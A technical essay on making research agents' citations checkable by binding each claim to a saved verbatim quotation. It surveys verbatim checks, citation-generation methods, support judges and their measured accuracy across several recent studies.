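If readers reward citations they do not open, developers have a reason to supply more of them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 24,000 conversations in which people compared two AI systems with web search, along with about 12,000 votes for the answer they preferred. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims attached to them.

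The votes do not isolate the effect of citations as an experiment would, because an answer with more citations may also draw on more searches or cover more of the topic. The votes also seem to conflict with the finding by Ding and colleagues that answers with five citations were trusted no more than answers with one. But each of Ding's participants saw the same number of citations on every answer, whereas Search Arena's users saw two answers side by side, where a difference in number is easy to notice. Developers often compare versions of a product side by side too.

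Ratings of single answers show a similar effect. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. A developer relying on such ratings would record an improvement even though the answer was still wrong.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a research agent. The first writes reports with 20 citations, 18 of which support their claims. The second writes reports with 40, of which 24 do. Users who don't open the links see only that the second version gives twice as many citations. They would have to open every link to find that 16 of those citations are bad, compared with two in the first version. If the developer chooses by popular vote, or trains the model on such votes, the second version may well win. Paying customers push for better citations when bad ones embarrass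 them, as KPMG's did, but only after somebody has checked them.

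## How a claim is tied to a quoted passage

Binding a claim means storing it with the exact words it is based on. Anyone who doubts the claim can then compare it with a short quotation instead of searching a long page.

### The procedure

The procedure below combines steps that existing systems mostly carry out separately. It starts from a draft report and the text of every page the research agent opened.

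1. Split each sentence of the draft into claims, and reword each claim so that it makes sense by itself.
2. Search the pages for a passage that bears on the claim. If there is none, search the web again, and if that fails too, go to step 6.
3. Store a record containing the claim, the page's address, the date of reading, a saved copy of the page's text, the quotation, and the quotation's position in that copy.
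4. Run the verbatim check, which looks for the quotation in the saved copy. If it is not there, go back to step 2.
5. Give the claim, the quotation and the text around it to a support judge, a person or model that grades the support as full, partial, none or contradicted.
6. Keep the claims that have full support. Narrow the others until a passage fully supports them, or delete them. Then put the sentence back together and repeat step 5 on the new wording.

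The verbatim check has to come before the support judge, because the judge compares the claim only with the text it is given. If a model invents a quotation to fit its claim, the judge will rate the claim as fully supported.

Publishers edit and delete pages, so without a saved copy, nobody can tell later whether the agent misquoted the page or the publisher changed it. The quoted passage's position also only makes sense relative to a fixed text.

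Step 1 splits the invented sentence about the drug trial into three claims: that the trial had 412 patients, that the drug cuts relapse by 30%, and that it improves survival. For the first two, step 2 finds the passage "Among 412 patients, relapse fell from 40% to 28% in those who completed the full course". For the third, it finds "the trial was not designed to test survival". Both quotations appear word for word on the page, so they pass the verbatim check. The judge then finds full support for the first claim, partial support for the second and none for the third.

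In step 6, the agent adds the missing condition to the second claim and deletes the third. The judge finds full support for the corrected sentence, and the finished record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a trial of 412 patients, relapse fell by 30%, from 40% to 28%, among those who completed the full course |
| Source | The address of the page behind citation 3 |
| Date of reading | 7 October 2026 |
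| Saved copy | The page's full text, as the agent received it |
| Quotation | "Among 412 patients, relapse fell from 40% to 28% in those who completed the full course" |
| Position | Starts at character 2,140 and runs for 87 characters |
| Calculation | (40 − 28) / 40 = 30% |
| Verbatim check | Exact match |
| Support | Full |

The record includes the calculation because the figure of 30% is not on the page. The record of the deleted survival claim is also worth keeping, so that an editor can see why the sentence no longer mentions survival.

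### The verbatim check

The strictest form of the check passes only if the whole quotation appears, character for character and unbroken, in the saved copy. It takes almost no computation and gives the same answer every time.

Models often fail this check when no software forces them to copy exactly, as tests of GopherCite showed. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model pick out safety concepts from 300 US accident reports and quote evidence for each. Of the quotations, 54% were exact when every prompt contained the same four worked examples, and 59% were exact when the examples came from reports similar to the one being analyzed.

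Some quotations fail to match only because of typography. A page may use curly quotation marks where the model typed straight ones, or a PDF's text may have a line break mid-sentence. The software can remove these differences by normalising both texts, which means applying the same changes to each before comparing them. It can safely convert quotation marks to one style and reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, because these changes almost never alter the meaning.

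Other common changes are riskier. Stripping all punctuation turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg" and "−3%" into "3%". NFKC, a standard way of normalising text, turns 10⁵ into 105. The record should keep the page's original characters, whatever changes the software makes for the comparison.

If a quotation contains an ellipsis, restoring the omitted text before passing the quotation to the judge is safer than only checking that the remaining pieces occur on the page in the right order. For example, "the trial was … designed to test survival" passes that check even though the omitted word is "not". If the omitted text is too long to restore, the agent can store two separate quotations.

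### The danger of loose matching

Some checks accept a quotation that is similar enough to the source text, even if it isn't an exact match. A common measure counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If there are d of these and the longer text has n characters, the similarity is 1 − d/n.

Suppose a page contains this sentence, which has 56 characters:

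> The treatment did not reduce deaths in patients over 65.

Omitting "not" and the space after it deletes four characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/56, or 92.9%. A check with a threshold of 90% would accept this quotation even though it reverses the finding. Changing "65" to "85" would give 98.2%. The problem is worse for longer quotations, since a 90% threshold allows 30 changed characters in a quotation of 300.

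No percentage threshold solves this, because the number of changed characters has little to do with how much the meaning changes. Loose matching is still useful for finding the passage behind a model's inexact quotation. The software should then discard the model's version, store the exact text from the page, and send that text to the judge.

The largest of these audits shows how much depends on the threshold. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EVis+*, describe a tool that helps geoscientists compare their data with published findings. It uses GPT-5-mini to extract findings from a collection of papers, with quoted passages as evidence. The researchers checked all 1,338 quoted passages that the tool produced from eight collections in geoscience, architecture and computer science. They normalised case, punctuation and hyphenation, then looked for the closest match anywhere in the collection:

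| Closest match in the papers | Share of quotations |
|---|---|
| Exact | 24.1% |
| Near-exact (at least 90% similar) | 41.9% |
| Paraphrased (60% to 90% similar) | 26.8% |
| Not found | about 7% |

Yang and colleagues count the first three groups as grounded in the literature, which gives 92.7%. The strict check gives 24.1%. The true share of acceptable quotations is probably between the two, because faults in converting PDFs to text may explain some of the near-exact matches. But the paraphrased group is too loose to count as quotation. For example, "The treatment reduced deaths in patients over 65" is about 84% similar to the sentence above, so it would fall into this group.

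The tool also credited 57 of the 1,240 grounded passages to the wrong paper. The researchers caught these errors in the audit by comparing the paper that contained the best match with the paper the tool cited. A check that accepted a match in any paper the agent had read would have missed them, so the verbatim check should search only the cited source. The researchers could ground every passage in two of the collections, but only 76.2% of passages in a set of ten papers on microalgae.

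A user who assessed the insights from that set found a different kind of error. The tool had stated that carbon dioxide above 10% reduces algal growth, but the cited paper had tested only 10%. The verbatim check cannot catch this because the error is in the claim, not the quotation. Users also asked for a direct link between each quoted passage and the claim it supports, which the binding record provides.

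### Choosing passages before writing

The procedure above adds quotations to a finished draft. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) reverses the order, so the model has a passage for each sentence before writing it.

The method has three steps. First, the model copies relevant passages from the source documents, and software drops any that it cannot find there by string matching. Second, the model groups the passages by the planned sentence they support. Third, it writes the text one sentence at a time, using the group for that sentence and the sentences already written. Each sentence cites the passages in its group.

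Slobodkin and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini answer questions at length and summarise several documents. In the version they gave to human annotators, the model planned and wrote the sentences in a single step. In the comparison method, Gemini cited whole documents as it wrote.

| Task | What the citation points to | Sentences with full support | Time to check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
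| Answering questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Passages chosen first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarising | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarising | Passages chosen first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

Annotators took about half as long to check sentences when they had passages. This is direct evidence that a quotation reduces the effort of checking, which is the quantity c in the model of when readers check. It does not show that readers would check more often, because the annotators were paid to check every sentence.

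Support rose for answers but fell for summaries. The drop is partly due to the stricter test, which checks each sentence against the quoted passage instead of the whole document. Of the 109 sentences that annotators marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the passage or in the next one. Quoting a little more would have fixed many of these. A model writing from selected passages still adds details from the surrounding text, so the support judge remains necessary.

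The method is slower and uses more computing than writing the text all at once, because each step needs a separate call to the model. A mistake in the first step can also carry through to the rest. If the model overlooks a passage that contradicts a finding, the later steps can't include it.

### Writing the claim and the quotation together

A model can also quote the evidence for each claim right after writing it, as GopherCite did. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this in a system called FullCite. Every claim must have a document identifier and a verbatim quotation of 20 to 512 characters.

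The simplest version relies on the prompt. The model has instructions to quote exactly, and nothing stops it from doing otherwise.

The second version, like GopherCite, uses software to block any next token that would depart from the source's text during a quotation. If the words "the trial was" appear only once on the page, followed by "not", a model that has quoted "the trial was" can only write "not" next, so it cannot drop the negation. If the output breaks the required format, the model starts again, up to three times, choosing tokens more randomly. If those attempts also fail, it replies that it cannot answer from the documents.

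The third version lets the model write freely and then corrects the quotation. The software finds the passage in the cited document that shares the most words with what the model wrote, and accepts it if the overlap is at least 0.7. The overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them. In one case, the model wrote "responsive" where the source had "responsible". The restricted version would have rejected this quotation, while the third version found the sentence and stored the source's wording.

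This measure would also match the sentence about deaths in patients over 65 with a copy that lacks "not", because the two share nine of ten words. This is less dangerous here than in an audit, because the software stores the original sentence, which includes "not". The stored quotation would contradict a claim that the treatment reduced deaths, so the support judge could catch the error.

Yeginbergen and colleagues tested the three versions with two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on questions about general knowledge (ASQA), biomedicine (BioASQ) and 32 specialist fields (ExpertQA). The table shows scores for finding the right passage, where 100 means the quotations matched the reference passages perfectly. The last row is a comparison method that writes the whole answer first, then retrieves a matching sentence for each part.

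| Method | ASQA (Qwen / Gemma) | BioASQ (Qwen / Gemma) | ExpertQA (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.8 / 12.4 | 6.2 / 28.8 | 5.6 / 16.0 |
| Restricted tokens | 55.1 / 30.0 | 17.4 / 20.8 | 27.2 / 27.3 |
| Corrected afterwards | 61.9 / 41.8 | 24.2 / 20.9 | 28.4 / 30.1 |
| Answer first, then retrieve | – / 75.1 | – / 16.8 | – / 32.7 |

A prompt alone did worst in five of the six comparisons between FullCite's versions, and correcting the quotation was at least slightly better than restricting tokens in all six. But most of the scores were low. The models were usually better at naming the right document than at finding the right words in it. They also tended to cite the documents that came first. With a prompt alone, 81.8% of the citations on BioASQ pointed to the first two of five documents, and neither correcting the quotation nor restricting tokens reduced this bias.

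The scores may understate how well the models did, because a different passage may support the claim as well as the reference passage does. For ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4-mini chose the reference passages and the researchers then reviewed them.

Enforcing quotations also made the models refuse more questions. On ASQA, the refusal rate was 0.2% with a prompt alone, 41.7% with corrected quotations and 56.6% with restricted tokens. Some of these refusals were probably right, since the documents did not always contain an explicit answer. Others may have occurred because the models had trouble with the format. When a quotation fails, a research agent should usually search again, which FullCite does not attempt.

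### Looking for evidence afterwards

The third option is to write the text first and then look for evidence. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) developed an early system of this kind, *RARR*, at Google. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023), RARR can find evidence for any text generator's output and edit whatever the evidence does not support, while keeping as much of the original as possible.

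That last condition stops a system from scoring well by deleting nearly everything, which would leave few unsupported claims. A high support score means little unless the system also preserves much of the original text. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) lists "preservation", a measure of how much of the original text survives the revision, among the ways to evaluate such systems.

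Finding citations after the text is written suits existing products because a developer can add this step without changing how the agent writes. Its weakness is that a search for support can usually find some page that agrees with the claim.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, mostly using one small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. They report a trade-off between correctness and coverage. Correctness combines two shares, the share of the model's citations that are right and the share of the reference citations that it found. Coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the response, not the share of claims that carry a citation. The most elaborate method of each kind scored as follows:

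| Dataset | Task | While writing: correctness / coverage | Afterwards: correctness / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking single claims | 94% / 27% | 77% / 74% |
| ALCE | Answering general questions | 21% / 37% | 42% / 75% |
| LongBench-Cite | Answering from long documents | 12% / 65% | 12% / 78% |
| REASONS | Citing scientific papers | 27% / 97% | 26% / 99% |

The trade-off is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterwards was better on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness was about equal. Human reviewers found every claim properly backed in 78% of the responses cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision matters most.

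The study is weak evidence for a general rule about when to cite, because its methods differ in much more than timing and some of its scores are puzzling. Coverage and the second part of correctness have almost the same definition, yet on FEVER the method that cites while writing scored 27% on one and 88% on the other. On ALCE, the best correctness score, 88%, came from a model that added citations after writing and retrieved no documents. Its score fell to 34% when retrieval was added, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval improves citations on every dataset.

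A developer can use more than one order. An agent can collect passages as it reads, write from them, and then run the full procedure on the finished draft to catch anything the writing model added.

### Anthropic's Citations API

Anthropic's Citations API offers part of this procedure as a commercial service. When a developer sends documents to Claude with citations turned on, the service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, which are the smallest units Claude can cite, according to Anthropic's documentation. Developers who want larger or smaller units can divide the text themselves.

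Each citation in the reply contains the cited text, the document's number and title, and a location. For plain text, the location is a pair of character positions, counted from zero. In an example from Anthropic, "The sky is blue." starts at character 20 and ends at character 36. For PDFs, the location is a page number. Anthropic doesn't charge for the cited text as output, which suggests that software copies it from the document instead of the model writing it out.

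According to Anthropic's cookbook, a collection of code examples, the service cites only documents and locations that the developer supplied. This rules out invented references and makes misquotation unlikely. The documentation also covers the case closest to a research agent, in which Claude's answer cites results that a search tool returned during the task.

The service does not guarantee a citation for every claim, and Anthropic tells developers to check that each field they extract from a document with it has at least one. A returned passage also may not support the whole claim. In a response that the software developer Simon Willison published on his weblog, Claude wrote that 18 organisations had models ranking above the original GPT-4, but left out that the ranking in the cited passage came from one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Because the passage is stored next to the claim, a reader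 can spot the omission in seconds.

Anthropic reports that in its own tests the service found more of the right citations, and fewer wrong ones, than prompting did. In Anthropic's launch announcement, a customer, Endex, reports that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. That figure covers invented sources and formatting, not whether the cited passages support the claims.

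The service's positions refer to the text that the developer sent, so the developer still has to save that text in the record, with the page's address and the date. The support judge is a separate step.

### When agents work from summaries

All of these methods assume that the writing model has the source's own words, but in many research agents it has only notes that other models condensed from the pages.

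Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what this does to citations. He gave a model the same questions with different kinds of shortened source material, and asked it to cite the numbered pieces of text it received. An entailment program then tested each citation twice, first against the shortened text and then against the original sentences. These are the results for 944 ASQA questions, using methods with a target length of a quarter of the original:

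| How the material was shortened | Citations supported by the shortened text | Citations supported by the original |
|---|---|---|
| Not shortened | 51% | 51% |
| Whole sentences selected | 49% | 49% |
| Individual words deleted | 53% | 10% |
| Summarised | 86% | 12% |

A developer who checked citations only against the notes would choose the summariser, because it has by far the highest score in the first column. Mody calls this mistake "attribution laundering", which means treating agreement with model-written text as support from the source.

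The original may support more than the 12% measured, because the summaries had no links back to their sources and Mody had to reconstruct them. For each piece of summary, the program took the ten source sentences with the most similar wording and kept those that entailed it by themselves. On average, it found a source for 41% of the pieces. A piece that correctly combined two source sentences would fail this test, and so would one that paraphrased heavily. The same program chose the sources and scored the citations, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. When a different program rescored 100 of the questions, the gap was similar, at 78% and 13%.

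The row for deleted words shows that citations can fail even without rewording. That method drops the less important words and keeps the rest as they appear in the source, but in Mody's setup the software did not record where the remaining words came from. Its citations were as bad as the summariser's. The selected sentences kept their identifiers, and their two scores are the same.

The model gave 34% of the expected answers when it had the full text, 26% when it had selected sentences making up a quarter of the text, and 19% when they made up a tenth. A summary can fit more facts into the same space, so agents will probably keep using summaries for long tasks.

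To keep each note tied to its sources, the agent saves the text of every page it opens and gives each useful passage an identifier. Every note lists the identifiers of the passages it is based on, and when a model merges two notes, the new note keeps both lists. The notes can be as short as needed because the exact words remain in storage.

Suppose a subagent reads the page about the invented drug trial, saves the sentence about relapse as passage 17, and writes the note "drug cuts relapse by 30% [17]". The lead agent merges this with a note about a second trial to get "two drugs cut relapse by 20% to 30% [17, 42]". Both notes omit the condition about completing the course. The support judge compares the sentence in the draft with passages 17 and 42 rather than with the notes, so it finds the words "in those who completed the full course".

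## What a matching quotation proves and what it leaves open

When a quotation passes the verbatim check, its words are on the page that the agent saved. As Nanyonga and colleagues point out, this does not show that the quotation supports the claim. It also does not show that the page is right. In one recent test, most models attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims, but even the best model's quotations fully supported fewer than 80% of its claims.

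### From copied words to a supported claim

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 clinical questions to answer from four practice guidelines on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from the guidelines' text. Some ask for a fact, some describe a patient and ask what to do, and others ask how to explain an option to a patient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all 14 models answered from the same sections. The researchers told the models to write two or three short sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to each claim.

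The researchers then followed each claim through successive tests:

- A claim is **cited** if a citation follows it before the next claim begins.
- It has a **verbatim quotation** if software finds at least one of its quotations in the cited section. The software ignores differences such as capital letters and accepts an ellipsis.
- It is **fully supported** if the quotations that passed the verbatim check support every point it makes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the support judge.

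Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them (98.0%) had a verbatim quotation. The quotations supported at least part of the claim in 643 cases, but the whole claim in only 244 (37.1% of all claims).

DeepSeek-V4-Flash next searched the guideline sections for the evidence missing from the quotations. It found passages for another 316 of Opus 5's claims, which raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. The table gives the results for seven of the 14 models, as percentages of all the claims each model made.

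| Model | Claims | With a verbatim quotation | Fully supported | After the search for missing passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
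| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

For about three-quarters of the claims that Opus 5 failed to support fully, the evidence was in the text it had received. Most of the gaps were therefore in the choice of quotation, not in the reading. (Strictly, the search shows that the evidence was available, not that the model used it. Opus 5 may also know these guidelines from training.)

The 85.1% is probably a little high because the same model searched for the missing passages and decided whether they were enough. Only the passages' wording got a second check. Even if a quarter of those decisions were wrong, the share would still be 73%, about twice the original figure.

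In the binding procedure, an agent narrows or deletes any claim that has only partial support. Before doing so, it should look for another passage in the pages it has already saved. If it had deleted every claim that fell short, Opus 5's answers would have lost 63% of their claims, most of which the guidelines supported.

The smallest models had other problems. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they covered only the last claim. Haiku 4.5 often changed the wording of the passages it quoted, and only 69.0% of its quotations passed the verbatim check. Searching for missing passages helped these models less, because the researchers looked for them only when a claim already had partial support.

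### What the quotations left out

Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types. Across all 14 models, 3,145 claims had a verbatim quotation that fell short without contradicting them:

| Type | What goes wrong | Share of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The claim makes a point that the quotation does not mention | 86.6% |
| Strength inflation | The claim is firmer than the quotation, as when "may consider" becomes "should" | 9.3% |
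| Scope inflation | The quotation is about a particular group, and the claim is about a wider one | 3.7% |
| Causal upgrade | The quotation reports an association, and the claim reports a cause | 0.4% |

In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation recommends counselling about "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia" but does not support the added detail about when to start. A clinician could confirm the dose and purpose from the quotation, but would have to open the guideline to check the timing.

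A second quotation can repair an addition if the source contains the missing point. The other three types are more serious because the claim goes further than the evidence and somebody has to rewrite it. They affected 54 of Opus 5's claims, or 8.2%, and in 40 of these the model had made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. There were only two outright contradictions among the 7,049 claims with a verbatim quotation.

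Scope inflation may be more common than the table suggests. The judge was given the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the surrounding text, so it could record scope inflation only if the quotation itself named the narrower group. If a model cuts the limiting condition out of the quotation, the claim can pass as fully supported. The binding procedure guards against this by also giving the judge the text around the quotation.

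Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.8% of the claims they accompanied, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.4, and claim length accounts for about a sixth of that gap. Of Opus 5's claims with a quotation, 52% had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.4 also did better on claims of fewer than 25 words, fully supporting 81.0% of them, while Opus 5 supported 59.3%. If Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of short and long claims, its overall score would have been about 45%.

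Opus 5 quoted about 1.2 characters for every character of its claims, roughly the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gemini's share of fully supported claims was twice as high. Gemini may have chosen better quotations, or it may have written claims that stayed closer to the guidelines.

### How far the result applies

A sentence that makes four points fails if the quotations support only three, even if any clinician would know the fourth. For example, GLM-5.2's answer named two statins, their doses and the size of the reduction in cholesterol, but its quotation supported only the claim that the drugs can achieve "high-intensity LDL-C reductions". A cardiologist may know which doses and percentages that phrase implies, but the judge has to ignore that knowledge. This strict standard suits the study's aim of giving a busy clinician an answer they can check without opening another document, but it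 does not measure how many claims were wrong.

Part of the gap came from the instructions, which asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supports every point in the claim, the models' quotations became about 27% longer. The share of claims fully supported by their quotations rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. Some of Opus 5's gain is probably chance, since two repeat runs with the original instructions gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Only GPT-4.1 mini got worse. Developers can make this change easily, but even the best model left about one claim in nine without full support.

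The questions and sources probably make the models look better than they would in a research agent's work. Each question came from a guideline section, so an answer existed, and Zhang and colleagues describe the setup as close to a best case. Two clinical professionals reviewed 135 questions from an earlier version. One approved them all, and the other approved 130 and suggested new wording for the other five. A research agent's question may have no answer, and the evidence on the open web may be missing or spread over several pages. The agent also often writes from notes that no longer contain the source's words.

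The percentages are therefore an unreliable guide to how any particular research agent will perform. The large difference between having a quotation and having full support is more likely to apply to other agents, because it appeared in every model and remained when the prompt changed.

### How a support judge works

An automatic support judge may be a general language model with written instructions or a smaller model that developers have trained for the task.

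Zhang and colleagues' instructions are a good example of the first kind. The judge may use only the quotation as evidence, though it can use the question to identify which patient the claim is about. It explains its reasoning and copies out the words that support the claim before choosing a grade. One contradicted point makes the whole claim "contradicted", and a judge that cannot decide between two grades picks the lower one. The software collects three verdicts and takes the majority.

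The ban on outside knowledge is hard to enforce. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini scored 48.6 out of 100 at checking claims based on common misconceptions, while their own trained judge, SEVA, scored 82.7. They attribute the difference to GPT-4o mini's tendency to rely on outside knowledge when a claim sounds right. SEVA has to cite the source at every step of its reasoning.

SEVA matches parts of the claim to the source and also suggests a correction. Given the claim "60% of participants significantly improved" and the source "60% of subjects showed improvement", it accepts the percentage, finds no basis for "significantly", and proposes removing the word. An agent can apply a correction like this directly, but with only a "not supported" verdict it would have to guess what is wrong.

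A bad verdict can still come with a detailed explanation. SEVA rejected the claim that a policy aimed to "reduce emissions" because the source's wording was "lowering greenhouse gas output". In another example, SEVA accepted "reduced mortality by 30%" when the source had "approximately one-third", with the explanation that the two were equivalent. The paper presents this as an improvement. The match may be close enough for some purposes, but a report that gives a precise percentage should have a source for it.

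### How often the judge is right

Researchers usually compare a judge with people by calculating Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned their own grades to cases at random, keeping the same number of each grade. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

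In the clinical study, two annotators graded the same 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 64 of them, or 91.4%. The agreement expected by chance was 39.6%, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or 0.858. The other annotator agreed with the judge on 62, for a kappa of 0.810. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.853, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

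In all 14 disagreements, the judge gave the lower grade. Both annotators accepted all 30 sampled claims that the judge had rated fully supported. This is encouraging for using such a judge as a filter, though zero errors in 30 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. The annotators were also authors on the paper, so they probably shared the paper's standard for full support.

The share of claims counted as fully supported depends on how strict the judge is. The annotators thought that four or five of the 30 claims graded "partial" deserved full marks. If the same proportion of Opus 5's partial claims did, its fully supported share would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%. A stricter judge lowers the share. Of the claims that had a quotation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 37.8%, GPT-5 mini passed 38.9%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 passed 29.6%.

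These levels of agreement are fairly new. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time on answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but warned against optimism because New Bing ran on GPT-4. A year later, *AttributionBench* (2024) concluded that the task was still very hard, even for a version of GPT-3.5 trained for it.

Current judges are better at detecting problems with claims than at classifying them. *GANDR* (2026) describes a judge for legal answers that sorts claims into four classes, three of which (partial, unsupported and miscited) mean the claim needs attention. It flagged 87.5% of the claims that two human annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. But it chose the same class as the annotators only 45.8% of the time, for a kappa of 0.275. The kappa between the annotators was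 0.846, so the cases were not hopelessly ambiguous. A developer could reasonably use this judge to decide which claims to recheck, but not to decide automatically which to delete and which to cite differently.

The 87.5% may also be too high for whole answers. The annotators graded claims that the tool had already split out of sentences, so they would not have noticed any claim it lost in the process.

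Judges also differ on when a claim overstates its source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with human annotators on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims. One of them, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that an annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models judged 624 claim-citation pairs from research agents' reports. They disagreed about factual support on 115 pairs (18%) and about the source's relevance on 263.

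*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that taking a vote among several judges doesn't solve the problem. If each judge has its own threshold, the majority verdict is just another threshold, and nobody knows whether it is right without a set of cases that people have graded. A vote can still remove some random errors, which is presumably why Zhang and colleagues took three verdicts from the same model.

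A judge can be good enough to measure a system and still be unreliable on individual claims. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared human verdicts with a judge's on 99 claims, which the judge had divided equally into supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. The people disagreed with some of the judge's verdicts, but many of the errors cancelled out, so they counted 37 supported claims and the judge counted 33. That is close enough for a researcher who wants an overall error rate, but errors that cancel out don't help a reader who wants to know whether one particular drug dose has support.

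### What gets past the judge

The share of surviving claims that are unsupported depends on both the judge's accuracy and how many claims were unsupported to begin with. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, 300 of them unsupported. The judge catches 85% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 700 supported ones.

| | Claims | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
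| Unsupported | 300 | 255 | 45 |
| Supported | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| Total | 1,000 | 325 | 675 |

Of the 675 claims that pass, 45 are unsupported. The judge has cut the error rate from 30% to 6.7%, but a report with 60 claims that passed would still contain about four unsupported ones on average. The judge also flags 70 supported claims, and an agent that deletes every flagged claim would lose them.

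These rates are assumptions, but they are close to what *GANDR* measured. In the example, 78% of the flags are justified, compared with 80.2% for the legal judge.

A judge can't make up for an agent that writes mostly unsupported claims, because the share of unsupported claims among those that pass also depends on the draft. With the same judge, if only 100 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, 1.8% of those that passed would be unsupported. If 600 were, it would be 20%.

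Weaker judges change the result too. On a test of 1,590 claims, SEVA missed 25.4% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the supported ones. At those rates, 525 of the 1,000 claims in the example would pass, of which 76 (14.5%) would be unsupported, and more than half of the flags would be false alarms. Yuan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to their training method, which rewarded the model more for naming an error than for finding none. SEVA is small, with 3 billion parameters, and its overall score of 69.0 is well below MiniCheck-7B's 81.2 and ClearCheck-8B's roughly 84, though those larger judges return only a yes or a no.

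Retries create another problem, because the binding procedure lets the agent try another quotation when a claim fails. A judge that catches 85% of unsupported claims passes the other 15%. If its mistakes on different quotations are independent, an unsupported claim has a 39% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.85³). The more often an agent retries, the larger the share of its accepted quotations that the judge accepted wrongly. It makes sense to limit the number of attempts and to have a different judge, or a person, check claims that passed only after several.

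### A faithful quotation from a bad source

A quotation can be exact and fully support its claim even though the source is wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that their own measure has this limitation, since a guideline may be out of date. Their collection includes a 2019 guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease and a 2025 guideline on high blood pressure. If the newer one has changed a recommendation, a model could quote the older one accurately and pass every test in the study.

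Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to check claims against the wider literature instead of the cited source alone. It reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, then plans several searches to cover the relevant literature. It summarises the documents it finds and goes back to each one with questions about details the summary may have left out. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches again. It then gives a verdict with a written rationale.

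The researchers tested DeepFact-Eval on 621 claims from research agents' reports in five fields. With GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of them correctly. The best of four conventional fact-checking programs, which mostly rely on short search extracts, reached 58.5%, and the best general research agent reached 69.1%. Using GPT-5 raised DeepFact-Eval's accuracy to 87.2%.

Those scores may be too high, because experts had revised the benchmark's answers after seeing verdicts and evidence from earlier AI checkers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. The experts often rejected its suggestions when it was wrong, but any of its mistakes that they accepted would raise its score. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated revision can tune a benchmark to the systems used in the process, and they plan regular expert reviews. Even by these scores, about one in seven of the claims that the GPT-4.1 version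 accepted was unsupported.

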